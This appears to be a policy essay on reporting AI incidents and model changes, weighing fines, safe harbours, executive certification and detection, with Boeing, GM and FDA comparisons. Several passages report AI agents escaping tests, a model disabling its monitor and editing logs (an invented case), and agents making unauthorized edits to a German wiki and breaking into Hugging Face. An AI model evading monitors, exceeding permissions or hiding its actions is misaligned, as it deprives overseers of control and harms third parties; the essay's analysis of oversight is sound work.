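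Cancer patients often become seriously ill with or without a new drug, so a single case usually proves nothing. It is far more useful to compare illness rates between patients who received the drug and those who didn't. The same probably applies to failed escapes in AI tests, which is another argument for the quarterly table. The companies' caution is understandable, though, because withholding a report that later proves important could be a disaster, while sending a useless one does them almost no harm.

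Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) models how fines affect the usefulness of banks' reports to the authorities. Governments require banks to report transactions that might involve money laundering, and fine them for missing any. The reports are useful because they convey a bank's judgement about which customers look suspicious. In the model, raising the fine beyond a certain point makes the reports less useful, because banks protect themselves by reporting nearly everyone and the authority can no longer tell whom they really suspected.

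The figures from earlier sections show how this could happen in AI. Suppose a developer isn't sure whether a minor event is reportable. If it is, not reporting it carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, an expected cost of $100,000. At $2,000 per person per day, a half-hour notice costs $125, so a cautious developer would file one whenever it saw more than a one in 800 chance that the event was reportable. If the only option were the $42,000 report from the first section, it would file only when that chance was above 42%. Shortening the form could therefore turn a developer that reports too little into one that sends officials hundreds of false alarms for every real case.

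A shorter form mainly encourages reports of events that would cause no trouble if they became known. It does little to get serious incidents reported, so a state could receive thousands of reports of harmless events and still not hear about the worst incident of the year.

Takáts suggests lower fines, together with a fee for each report so that banks think before filing. A fee would be an odd way to encourage candour from AI developers, but requiring a sentence on why the event might matter could also make them think before filing. Developers could also rate how confident they are that it matters, which would preserve the judgement that is lost when companies report everything. Officials could then start with the reports rated most likely to matter and check later whether a company's ratings had been honest.

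California may soon face this problem. In November 2026 the state released recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let officials order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Expanded reporting would bring in more notices, and the shutdown power would give developers another reason to be vague about serious incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. On the figures in the example, a single developer would send about four short notices every working day, and the office would need staff who could recognise the urgent ones.

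## How can model changes be reported without a filing for each one?

A developer chooses when to change its models, so it usually knows about a change in advance and has a reason for it. That leaves much less to investigate than after an unplanned incident. Changes are also far more common than incidents. A company that adjusts its main product four or five times a week makes about 60 changes a quarter, and few of them would interest a regulator.

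The main deterrent to reporting is also different. An incident report can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. A change report rarely embarrasses anyone, but it can lead to retesting or a delayed release, so triggered cost matters most. Suppose a developer spends 60 hours preparing a report and must then wait two weeks to release a change that would add $100,000 a day to its profits. At the rates used earlier, preparing the report costs $15,000, while the wait costs $1.4 million.

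A company that releases the change without reporting it permanently avoids most of that cost. Officials who find out later can make it withdraw the change, but they can't delay a release that has already happened. If the company has a 10% chance of being caught and the sanction is $1 million, not reporting costs it $100,000 on average, while reporting costs $1,415,000. If it could release the change on the day it sent the report, reporting would cost only $15,000.

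### What can change in a deployed model

Retraining alters a model's weights, but a developer can also change how an AI product behaves without changing them. It can rewrite the system instructions, the standing directions a model receives before a user types anything. It can also adjust the safeguards, connect the model to new tools, or let customers use it for new purposes.

| What changes | Usually minor | Possibly serious |
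|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining a model to give shorter answers | Retraining that makes it much better at finding security flaws |
| System instructions | A friendlier greeting | An instruction to finish tasks without asking for approval |
| Safeguards | Fixing a filter that blocks recipes | Switching off a filter on questions about toxins |
| Tools | A more accurate calculator | The ability to run code on other people's computers |
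| Permitted uses | Offering the product in another language | Letting customers use it to control laboratory equipment |

The danger of a model change depends on whether it gives the model a dangerous ability, gives it more opportunity to act, or removes something that would have stopped it from causing harm. The amount of engineering work is a poor guide to that danger. One new line in the system instructions could let an agent act without supervision, while months of retraining may only make the model better at telling jokes.

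### Boeing's flight-control software

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an earlier 737, it fitted larger engines, which made the nose pitch up during one extreme manoeuvre, a sharp turn at high speed. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. In June 2015 its employees told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS could operate only in that manoeuvre. The group would decide how much training pilots needed before flying the new version.

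Boeing then expanded MCAS, which had originally worked at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound, to work from about 0.2. The new range covered nearly all of the aircraft's speeds, including those at takeoff and landing. Boeing accepted this account in the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* it signed with the U.S. Department of Justice in 2021.

In August 2016 the training group, which did not know about the expansion, provisionally decided that pilots of the earlier 737 would need only "Level B" training, a few hours on a computer or tablet. Three months later, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague's first thought was that they would have to update a description in a manual.

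Neither of them corrected the group's understanding. Instead, the chief technical pilot twice asked the group to delete MCAS from its report, saying that the system operated outside normal flight. The final report, in July 2017, didn't mention MCAS, and neither did U.S. airlines' manuals. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people, and MCAS had activated on both flights.

Telling the group would have taken one email, but the group might then have required training in a full-flight simulator. Boeing put the cost of that training at $243.6 million. Days before the discovery in the simulator, the chief technical pilot had written that telling regulators about a different change to the flight controls would be "a huge threat" to the training decision. Years earlier, while preparing for a 2013 meeting about how to play down MCAS, Boeing had concluded that every new "buzzword" meant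 costs for changed manuals and training, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site.

The motive is unusually well documented, and it was a triggered cost. (A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so the admissions are Boeing's alone.)

Other Boeing employees had disclosed the expansion to the FAA officials who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. The FAA's training group had different staff and reporting lines from those officials, and it learned of the change only after the first crash. A single notice to everyone who had relied on the old description would have reached the training group before then, even if the two pilots had said nothing.

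The criminal case has ended without a conviction. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December, and the two sides then agreed that Boeing would not be prosecuted if it paid $1.1 billion in fines and took remedial action (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The trial court dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Victims' families challenged the outcome and lost on 31 March 2026, and the appeals court refused to rehear the case on 22 May. Its ruling took effect on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

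### The switch that kept its number

General Motors caused trouble by hiding an improvement to an ignition switch. In the early 2000s it began fitting cars such as the Saturn Ion and later the Chevrolet Cobalt with a switch that turned too easily. A bump in the road could move the key out of position, which stopped the engine and could disable the airbags. In April 2006 the engineer in charge of the switch, Raymond DeGiorgio, approved a version with a new spring and plunger that took more force to turn. The new switch kept the old part number, which is recorded as "No P/N change" in a chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014).

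An employee investigating the crashes later noticed that the airbag problems stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. DeGiorgio denied it in 2009 and later under oath, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* explains that the change became widely known only when a plaintiff's expert X-rayed switches from different years. The supplier, Delphi, confirmed the change in October 2013, seven and a half years after DeGiorgio approved it. A new part number would have been a warning sign to GM's investigators and federal regulators, according to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*.

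It is much less clear why the part number stayed the same than why Boeing's pilots kept quiet. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor who investigated for GM, concluded "there is no question" DeGiorgio knew he was approving a change. DeGiorgio said he couldn't remember approving it. He had approved the original switch although he knew it didn't meet GM's specifications, so a new number might have drawn attention to that decision. But he also signed an order authorising Delphi to alter the part, which would be odd if he wanted to leave no trace. He may have wanted to avoid internal paperwork, or not thought about the number. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*.

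GM's later silence is easier to judge. By spring 2012 its staff knew that the switch could disable airbags, and federal rules gave the company five days to report a safety defect, but it took about 20 months. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, employees held back the recall until GM could "fully package, present, explain and handle" the problem. GM admitted failing to disclose the defect and forfeited $900 million. The charges covered 2012 to 2014, so they are not evidence of DeGiorgio's motive in 2006.

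An AI developer could repeat the mistake by strengthening a safeguard without changing the model's name or version number. Outside researchers might notice that the model had stopped doing something dangerous, but they wouldn't know why, or whether some customers were still running the older version. Improvements therefore belong in the record too. They can be awkward to report, because announcing that a filter now works may mean admitting that it didn't work before.

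### How medical-device makers get changes approved in advance

The FDA has dealt with frequent product changes for decades. Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must file again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use.

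The manufacturer decides for itself whether a change qualifies. FDA guidance from 2017 leads it through a series of questions about software, which come down to these:

- Does the change only improve cybersecurity, or only restore the device to the specification that the FDA cleared? If so, the manufacturer doesn't need to file.
- Does the change create or alter a risk of significant harm, or make a new safety control necessary? If so, it probably does.
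- Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? Again, it probably needs to file.

If the manufacturer decides against filing, it writes down the change and its reasons, often in a memo that the industry calls a "letter to file". The company keeps the memo, and FDA inspectors can ask to see it. The rules are stricter for high-risk devices, whose makers need approval for changes that affect safety or effectiveness and must describe lesser changes in periodic reports.

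This avoids many filings, but it relies on companies to judge their own changes. A company that wants to avoid a new submission can write a persuasive memo, and nobody outside the company may read it for years.

AI devices are difficult to regulate with a filing for each change because their makers may want to retrain them every few months. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) cases within 90 days, not counting time it spends waiting for the manufacturer. A company that had to file for four retrainings a year could spend most of the year with an application under review. It might reasonably retrain less often, and patients would get an older, less accurate product.

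The FDA uses predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device, and the FDA authorises them along with the device, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. Plans are available for all three main routes to market, including the approval process for high-risk devices, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

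Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the planned changes, an account of how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects.

A company that makes software to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might want to retrain it every quarter on images from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients, and do no worse than the current version on images from women, children or any brand of X-ray machine. The company could send a new version to hospitals only if it passed, but could then do so straight away. The plan wouldn't cover adding tumour detection later, so the ordinary rules would apply to that change.

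The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and another version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that the final text differed little from the draft, except that it covered AI in general instead of machine learning alone.

These plans keep the tests while reducing the burden each change triggers. The manufacturer does more work at the start, but it waits for the FDA once instead of four times a year. It also has to commit to a passing score before it knows the result, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

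The approach suits a device with one job better than a general-purpose model. The maker of the X-ray software can define a mistake and count how many occur. Nobody can list everything a chatbot might do after retraining, so a plan for one could cover only the risks the developer had thought to test. The FDA can also refuse to let a device onto the market, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to propose a good plan. The AI authorities in California, New York and Illinois lack that power.

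### What the AI rules require when a model changes

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for a substantially modified model, with basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also say whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer that already publishes this information in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, meets this requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*.

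The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. This avoids many trivial reports, but it also lets each company set its own standard. And a developer that gives a model new tools or permits new uses may argue that it hasn't modified the model at all.

The European code of practice is more specific. Under the governance framework that sets out how it intends to comply, OpenAI will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Its examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Including new uses and integrations would cover some changes to tools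 and permitted uses that California's rule might not cover.

OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

A company making 60 changes a quarter would make about 120 between those reviews. The main trigger for reporting is also fairly high, because a change can increase a model's risk without undermining the case that the risk is acceptable. Officials might hear nothing until several such changes had used up most of the safety margin. The exception for models due for replacement could also leave gaps in reporting if the replacement is late or customers keep using the old model.

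OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. A better reporting system could rely largely on such tests to decide which changes need a filing, provided that the company had to run them.

### Three classes of change

A developer could record most changes in a log, describe a smaller number in a quarterly summary, and notify officials in advance about the few that matter most. As with incidents, how a change is reported should depend on facts an engineer can check without judging whether the change is "substantial".

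A developer would notify officials in advance if a change did any of the following:

- It removed or weakened a safeguard or monitoring tool described in the model's last report.
- It let the model act in a new way on systems outside the company, for example by spending money or running code there.
- It opened the model to a use that the last report had ruled out.
- It raised the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by more than a set amount.

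The quarterly summary would cover changes that met none of these conditions but measurably raised or lowered a model's score on a safety test, and would give the scores before and after. Large developers in California could add the summary as a page in the risk summaries they already send.

Everything else would go into the log. Software could record the date, the part that changed, the person who approved the change, the test results and a new version number. The version number is the AI equivalent of the part number that GM didn't change, and it should change whenever the weights, instructions, safeguards or tools do. The log would stay with the developer, like a letter to file, but officials could ask to see it.

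Suppose a developer makes 60 changes in a quarter. If each one needed a 30-hour report, the reports would take 1,800 hours.

| Class | Changes | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 50 | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Summarised quarterly | 8 | 3 hours | 24 |
| Notified in advance | 2 | 60 hours | 120 |
| All | 60 | | 149 |

Reporting time falls by 92%, even though the two most important changes each get twice as much attention as before. Spending an hour discussing how to sort each change would bring the total to 209 hours, which is still a large saving. The saving depends much more on keeping the top class small. If eight of the 50 logged changes needed full notice instead, the total would rise to about 628 hours.

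Reporting takes staff hours and can also delay a change, as the two-week wait at the start of this section showed. The advance notice could be short, perhaps five working days, and the developer shouldn't need permission to proceed. That would give officials time to ask a question or warn another agency, but not to repeat the developer's tests. A longer wait would allow a better check, but it would also give companies more reason to call a serious change a minor one. In the earlier example, a wait of five consecutive days would still cost the developer $500,000 in lost profit, so even a short wait should apply to very few changes.

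Urgent repairs need an exception. If a developer discovers that people are using a model to design a toxin, it should fix the filter the same day and send the notice afterwards.

A developer could file a plan like those for medical devices to cover changes it expects to repeat. Suppose it retrains a coding model every month and each version gets slightly better at finding security flaws. The plan could set the tests, a maximum score and the safeguards that would stay in place. Versions that met these conditions would go into the quarterly summary, and only a version that exceeded the maximum would need advance notice. State officials couldn't approve the plan as the FDA does, because developers don't need their approval to release a model. But they could read it and object, and the developer would have committed to a limit in writing.

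### Splitting one large change into many small ones

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, as some factories may have done with the chemicals in the pollution inventory. A developer could stay below a threshold by dividing a large change into several small ones.

Suppose a developer must give notice if a change raises a model's score on a biology test by more than 5 points. The developer wants to release a version that scores 15 points higher, so it makes five updates that add 3 points each. If it compares each update only with the previous version, none of them needs a notice.

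The remedy is to compare each version with the last one for which the developer filed a notice. The first update is 3 points above that version and the second is 6 points above it, so the second needs a notice. The fourth is 6 points above the second and needs another. A developer that splits the change therefore files two notices instead of one and goes through two waiting periods. The FDA similarly advises manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared and to consider the combined effect of all the changes since then.

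The quarterly summary must not reset the comparison. If it did, a developer could add 4 points every quarter and reach 16 in a year without giving notice.

Test scores also vary from one run to the next, so a developer near the limit could repeat a test until it got a low enough score. The log should therefore include every run.

Comparing scores doesn't help much when the danger comes from a combination of changes. In January a developer might give an agent a longer memory, in February let it run overnight, and in March drop the requirement that a person approve each purchase under $50. Each change could look harmless on its own, but together they produce an agent that can pursue a plan for weeks and spend money while nobody is watching, which no biology or hacking test would reveal.

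Developers could treat changes that serve the same project as one change, but the company would decide what counts as a project. A more reliable method is to test the whole product once a quarter, with its current instructions, tools and safeguards, and compare it with the version in the last notice. The tester would also list every permission the agent had gained since then. That list might take an engineer a morning to write, and it would show the memory, the overnight runs and the unapproved purchases together.

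## What should an honest report earn, and what should concealment cost?

A shorter form does little for a company that mainly worries about what officials will do after reading it. That company will compare how the government treats developers that report with how it treats developers it catches hiding something. Raising every penalty makes both outcomes worse for the company, because a developer that reports an incident can still be fined for the incident itself.

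Suppose a developer has broken a promise in its published safety framework, and the fine for the breach is $1 million. A report costs $50,000 to prepare. If the developer hides the breach, there is a 20% chance that officials find out, in which case it pays the fine plus another $1 million for the concealment. The table leaves out lawsuits and publicity.

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
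|---|---|---|---|
| Original fines | $1.05 million | $400,000 | Silence, by $650,000 |
| Both fines tripled | $3.05 million | $1.2 million | Silence, by $1.85 million |
| Only the concealment fine tripled | $1.05 million | $800,000 | Silence, by $250,000 |
| Breach fine cut to $200,000 for companies that report | $250,000 | $400,000 | Reporting, by $150,000 |
| Both the cut and the tripled concealment fine | $250,000 | $800,000 | Reporting, by $550,000 |

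Tripling both fines nearly triples the advantage of staying silent. Tripling only the fine for concealment helps, but staying silent is still cheaper than reporting. A discount for companies that report makes reporting cheaper without raising any fine.

The discount gives a developer less reason to keep its promises, because it now expects to pay $250,000 instead of $400,000 for breaking its framework. A heavier fine for concealment can make up for this. If that fine were $3 million, officials could charge a company up to $750,000 for a breach it reports without making reporting more expensive than silence.

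### What each kind of protection removes

A discount reduces only the government's penalty. The laws in California and New York offer few protections against lawsuits, publicity or the cost of repairs.

| Protection | What it removes | What the company still faces | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced fine | Some or all of the government's penalty | Lawsuits, publicity, delay | No set discount |
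| Bar on using the report as evidence | The report's value in a case against the company | Cases built on logs or witnesses | No |
| Confidentiality | Publicity from the report itself | Action by officials who read it | Yes, but officials may share reports |
| Removal of names | The company's link to a published account | Action by officials, guesses by outsiders | Only in public summaries |
| Time to correct the fault | Penalties for a fault the company repairs quickly | Claims for harm already done | No |

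The fines in the state laws are maximums, so officials could already seek a smaller fine from a company that came forward. But the company's lawyers can't rely on this, because nobody has promised it.

Confidentiality also gives companies only partial protection. An exemption from public records law lets the state refuse a journalist's request for a report, but somebody suing the company might still get a copy through the court. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, urge lawmakers to settle in advance whether courts can order companies to hand over their reports. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected reports from such orders. Physicians had an obvious interest in saying so, but their answer fits the other evidence on fear of blame.

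The European rules offer a little more reassurance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That doesn't stop officials from using the reported facts. For example, a company that reports that its model disabled its monitor can suffer a lot of damage without admitting wrongdoing.

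Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, lets a company send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The company must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The article, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, also restricts investigations that alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation. These provisions give a company more time to get its report right, but they don't reduce its penalty for correcting the fault.

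### Separating reports from liability

Michael Chatzipanagiotis argued in a 2026 article that the AI Act's reporting rules should follow aviation in separating reporting from liability and having independent authorities investigate incidents. Ansari, who summarises the article, adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

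In the invented case of the edited logs, the company would tell an independent investigator that its model had switched off a monitor and hidden the fact. Prosecutors couldn't use that report to prove that the company had broken its promise to monitor the model. But the company would remain liable for what happened, and prosecutors could still demand the logs, question the engineer and bring the same case.

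Lawmakers would also have to decide whether prosecutors could use the report as a lead. Allowing this would leave little protection, because prosecutors could learn from the report which logs to request. If lawmakers forbid it, prosecutors may later struggle to show that they found their evidence independently. It would help if prosecutors never saw the report, but in Illinois it goes directly to the Attorney General.

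The European Commission expects Article 73 to ensure accountability as well as detect risks early. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries and found that systems rarely pursue both goals, because a company won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine it. They suggest that governments could run separate systems, one for learning and one that can lead to regulatory action.

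Independence doesn't guarantee that companies will take part, though. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railroads, modelled on the one for aviation. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

There is also evidence that reporting to someone with the power to punish can be useful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari, which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. Removing every consequence of a report might lose that benefit, which is a reason to reduce penalties for those who report rather than waive them entirely.

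### Proposals for AI

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose safe harbours that would protect developers from liability arising from their reports. They would model these on existing environmental and financial regulations, and combine them with sanctions for companies that misreport negligently or deliberately.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a narrower version, in which a company could receive a lower penalty or immunity if it found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. Some serious or bad-faith cases would be excluded. The approach resembles the EPA's Audit Policy. The auditing condition rewards companies for looking for violations, but it wouldn't cover one that an engineer discovered by happening to notice odd timestamps. AI developers will probably find many incidents by accident,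 so a smaller penalty reduction should be available for those.

Other proposals are less detailed. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation regulation as evidence that regulators can require reports without punishing those who make them, and suggest a similar approach for Article 73. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), on India, recommends liability protection for good-faith reports and giving participants anonymised findings from the rest of the industry. Kolt and colleagues would also share safety information, but only with developers that contribute some, so an honest report would earn a company useful knowledge as well as leniency.

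"Safe harbour" has another meaning in AI policy. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses it for legal protection of outside researchers who report flaws in good faith, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends such protection for independent evaluators. This protection doesn't reduce a developer's penalty for reporting its own incident. But if researchers can look for problems without fear of a lawsuit, they are more likely to expose what a developer conceals, which gives the developer another reason to be honest.

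A safe harbour for frontier developers could combine these ideas on the following terms:

- The company reports promptly, before officials or outsiders expose the incident.
- It repairs the fault by an agreed date and corrects the report as it learns more.
- The protection covers only what the report accurately describes.
- Deliberate violations get no protection, and neither do failures that continue because the company didn't make a promised repair.
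- Injured people can still sue, using evidence that doesn't come from the report.

The fourth condition needs careful wording because repeated occurrences of the same failure could count as one incident or many, a question that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved. A model might try the same escape 300 times in a week of testing. If the second attempt made the company a repeat offender, the company would lose its protection before anyone could have fixed the problem.

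The discount should also shrink gradually with delay. If a company loses the whole discount after 72 hours, it has little reason to come forward on the fourth day. Regulators could instead take 90% off the fine for a report made in the first three days and 50% off for one made during the next month, if nobody else has already exposed the incident.

### What victims and the public could lose

If a company's report is the only clear account of what went wrong, a rule that keeps it out of court could leave an injured person unable to prove a claim. Allowing claims based on independent evidence helps only if such evidence exists and the person knows to look for it. A developer should therefore have to notify anyone its model has harmed, and that person should be able to use the notice in court. The developer should also have to keep its logs, because plaintiffs could still ask for the records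 behind a protected report, which gives developers a reason to keep fewer of them.

Victims don't always get the evidence under ordinary law either. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. A safe harbour that required a company to preserve its records could leave some plaintiffs better off, though it would hurt those who could have used the report itself.

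Companies might also disclose trivial problems to gain protection for serious ones. A developer could report forty failed escape attempts and hope for leniency over an unreported theft of model weights. Limiting protection to the facts in each report prevents this. Officials would also have to keep inspecting companies that report often, because a long list of minor problems gives them little evidence about what a company left out.

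Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the public has an interest in knowing which companies' models cause trouble. Some details can reasonably stay private. Kolt and colleagues would let a report to other developers describe a hazardous use of a model but leave out the model's design, training methods and data. The state could publish a similarly limited account of each serious incident after, say, six months, to give the company time to repair the fault.

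Protection for confidential reports could also reduce voluntary publication. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's public disclosures. If the law protected only what companies told the state, a company's lawyers might recommend a full confidential report and no blog post. Lawmakers could extend the protection to a public account of the same incident, while still letting prosecutors use misleading claims about safety. The two would be hard to separate, since these accounts often include a claim that the company handled the incident well.

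Removing names probably won't hide a frontier developer's identity. Kolt and colleagues point out that readers may be able to infer it from the tests a report describes. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that rare combinations of categories can identify a case even without a name. For example, a summary of "one breach of an AI model-sharing platform during a hacking test, July 2026" could refer only to OpenAI.

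Anonymous reporting works better when there are many contributors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that pooled data on medical malpractice claims led to improvements in practice that helped reduce deaths sharply. It recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, plus a voluntary, anonymised database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The database could suit the thousands of businesses that use AI agents. Officials can realistically offer temporary confidentiality to the few companies that build the largest models, but probably not anonymity.

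### Does a $1 million fine matter?

A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, while one with $20 billion does so in less than half an hour. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected cost of a $1 million fine is $100,000 for either company.

That can be enough for a report with no other consequences, since it is more than twice the $42,000 that the hypothetical incident report in the first section cost to prepare. But it is far too little for the severe incident in the second section, where concealment would be cheaper than reporting unless the sanction for it reached $29 million.

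Larger fines could depend on how long the concealment lasted or on the company's revenue. The table shows the expected fine at a 10% chance of discovery, assuming officials impose the maximum.

| Sanction for concealment | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million in total | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $9 million | $9 million |
| 3% of annual revenue | $1.5 million | $60 million |

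Daily fines, which the FRONTIER bill proposes, give a company a reason to report today rather than next week. They can also trap a company that has already waited, because confessing costs more each day. Suppose the fine is $1 million a day and a company has hidden an incident for 60 days. Confessing now would cost it $60 million. If it hides the incident for a full year and has a 10% chance of being caught, it expects to pay $36.5 million. A company that comes forward before anyone finds out should therefore owe only a small part of the accumulated fine.

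Fines tied to revenue stay effective as companies grow. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a general-purpose model provider's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The fixed amount matters because a new company can have a powerful model but very little revenue. Even so, for a company with $500 million in revenue, 3% is only $15 million, about half the fine that the severe incident would require.

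A large fine is also less of a threat if nobody can tell when the violation began. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and backs this duty with fines. But as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, the Act sets no number of days. (The code of practice does, for companies that sign it.)

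As another kind of sanction for voluntary schemes, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A developer might deposit $50 million and recover $10 million a year. The government then doesn't have to collect a fine, but a developer that cheats still loses the money only if somebody finds out.

### Making executives sign

A manager who hides an incident to protect a release date may never pay any of the company's fine. Personal certification would give that manager something to lose. American law already requires chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison. An AI developer's head of safety could similarly sign a quarterly statement that the company had reported every incident the signer knew to be reportable.

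A quarterly certificate would also fill a gap in laws against false statements. Cruise admitted to a crime because it filed a report that left out the worst fact. A company that files nothing has made no false statement, so a law that punishes only lies can make silence safer than a misleading report. If a certificate were due every quarter, a company could stay silent only if someone signed a false one.

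However, severe personal liability could discourage reporting. Suppose the head of safety signs a certificate in April that appears accurate, and in June an engineer finds that a model edited its logs in March. If signing any false certificate is a crime, the head of safety can't report the incident without confessing to one. Few people would accept even a small risk of prison, though a company may accept a $5 million loss as a cost of business.

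The person who signs would also have a reason to avoid learning too much, and colleagues might be reluctant to bring bad news. An engineer who thinks a discovery could send a manager to prison may be tempted to call it a disk error. Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified and facing reprisals is a primary reason individuals don't report incidents, and that this fear persists even in anonymous systems.

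Criminal penalties should therefore apply only to people who knowingly lie or conceal, and correcting a certificate soon after learning that it was wrong should be a complete defence. The head of safety could then report the March incident in June without risking prosecution over the April statement, and would commit a crime only by hiding it. The certificate should also list which teams the signatory asked and which logs they checked, so that readers could see any gaps in their checks. Fining the company is a better way to punish carelessness, because a company can admit a mistake more easily than the person who made it.

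## How would anyone know that reports are missing?

California will publish its first summary of incident reports in January 2027. If it lists three critical safety incidents, there may have been only three. There may also have been thirty, of which developers noticed fifteen and reported three. The count would be the same in both cases, so officials need another source of information to tell whether incidents are going unreported.

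A simpler form will achieve very little unless developers also believe that such a source exists. Suppose filing a report costs nothing, and an incident would cost the developer $3 million if it became known. The table shows how large the sanction for concealment must be for reporting to cost the developer no more than staying silent.

| Chance of discovery | Sanction needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $297 million |
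| 10% | $27 million |
| 50% | $3 million |
| 75% | $1 million |

If an unreported incident had a 1% chance of being discovered and drew California's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine would be about $10,000. A developer seeking only to minimize costs would therefore report an incident only if the consequences of reporting it would cost less than that, even if filing were free.

### What outsiders can find

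In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned researcher, were searching the internet for signs of AI agents acting without permission. They found the messages that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. Nobody had tipped them off, and they weren't auditing OpenAI's systems (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*).

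The researchers' detective work was impressive, but the agents had made the search unusually easy. They made more than 15,000 edits in May and June, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The edits were on a public website for another two months before the researchers found them. If an agent had left a single message in the comments under an old blog post, probably nobody would ever have noticed it.

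Victims can discover incidents too, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke in. But a victim may see an attack without knowing that an AI developer's test caused it.

Neither method works for an event that stays inside a company. In the invented case of the edited logs, there would be no trace on the open web and no victim to complain. Testing the finished model wouldn't reveal the edits either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

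A company's own safety publications don't show which incidents went unreported. Stan argues that OpenAI published categories of risk, such as a model sometimes evading oversight, but withheld specific incidents. A reader would know that such incidents happened, but not how often or to whom.

### What employees can report

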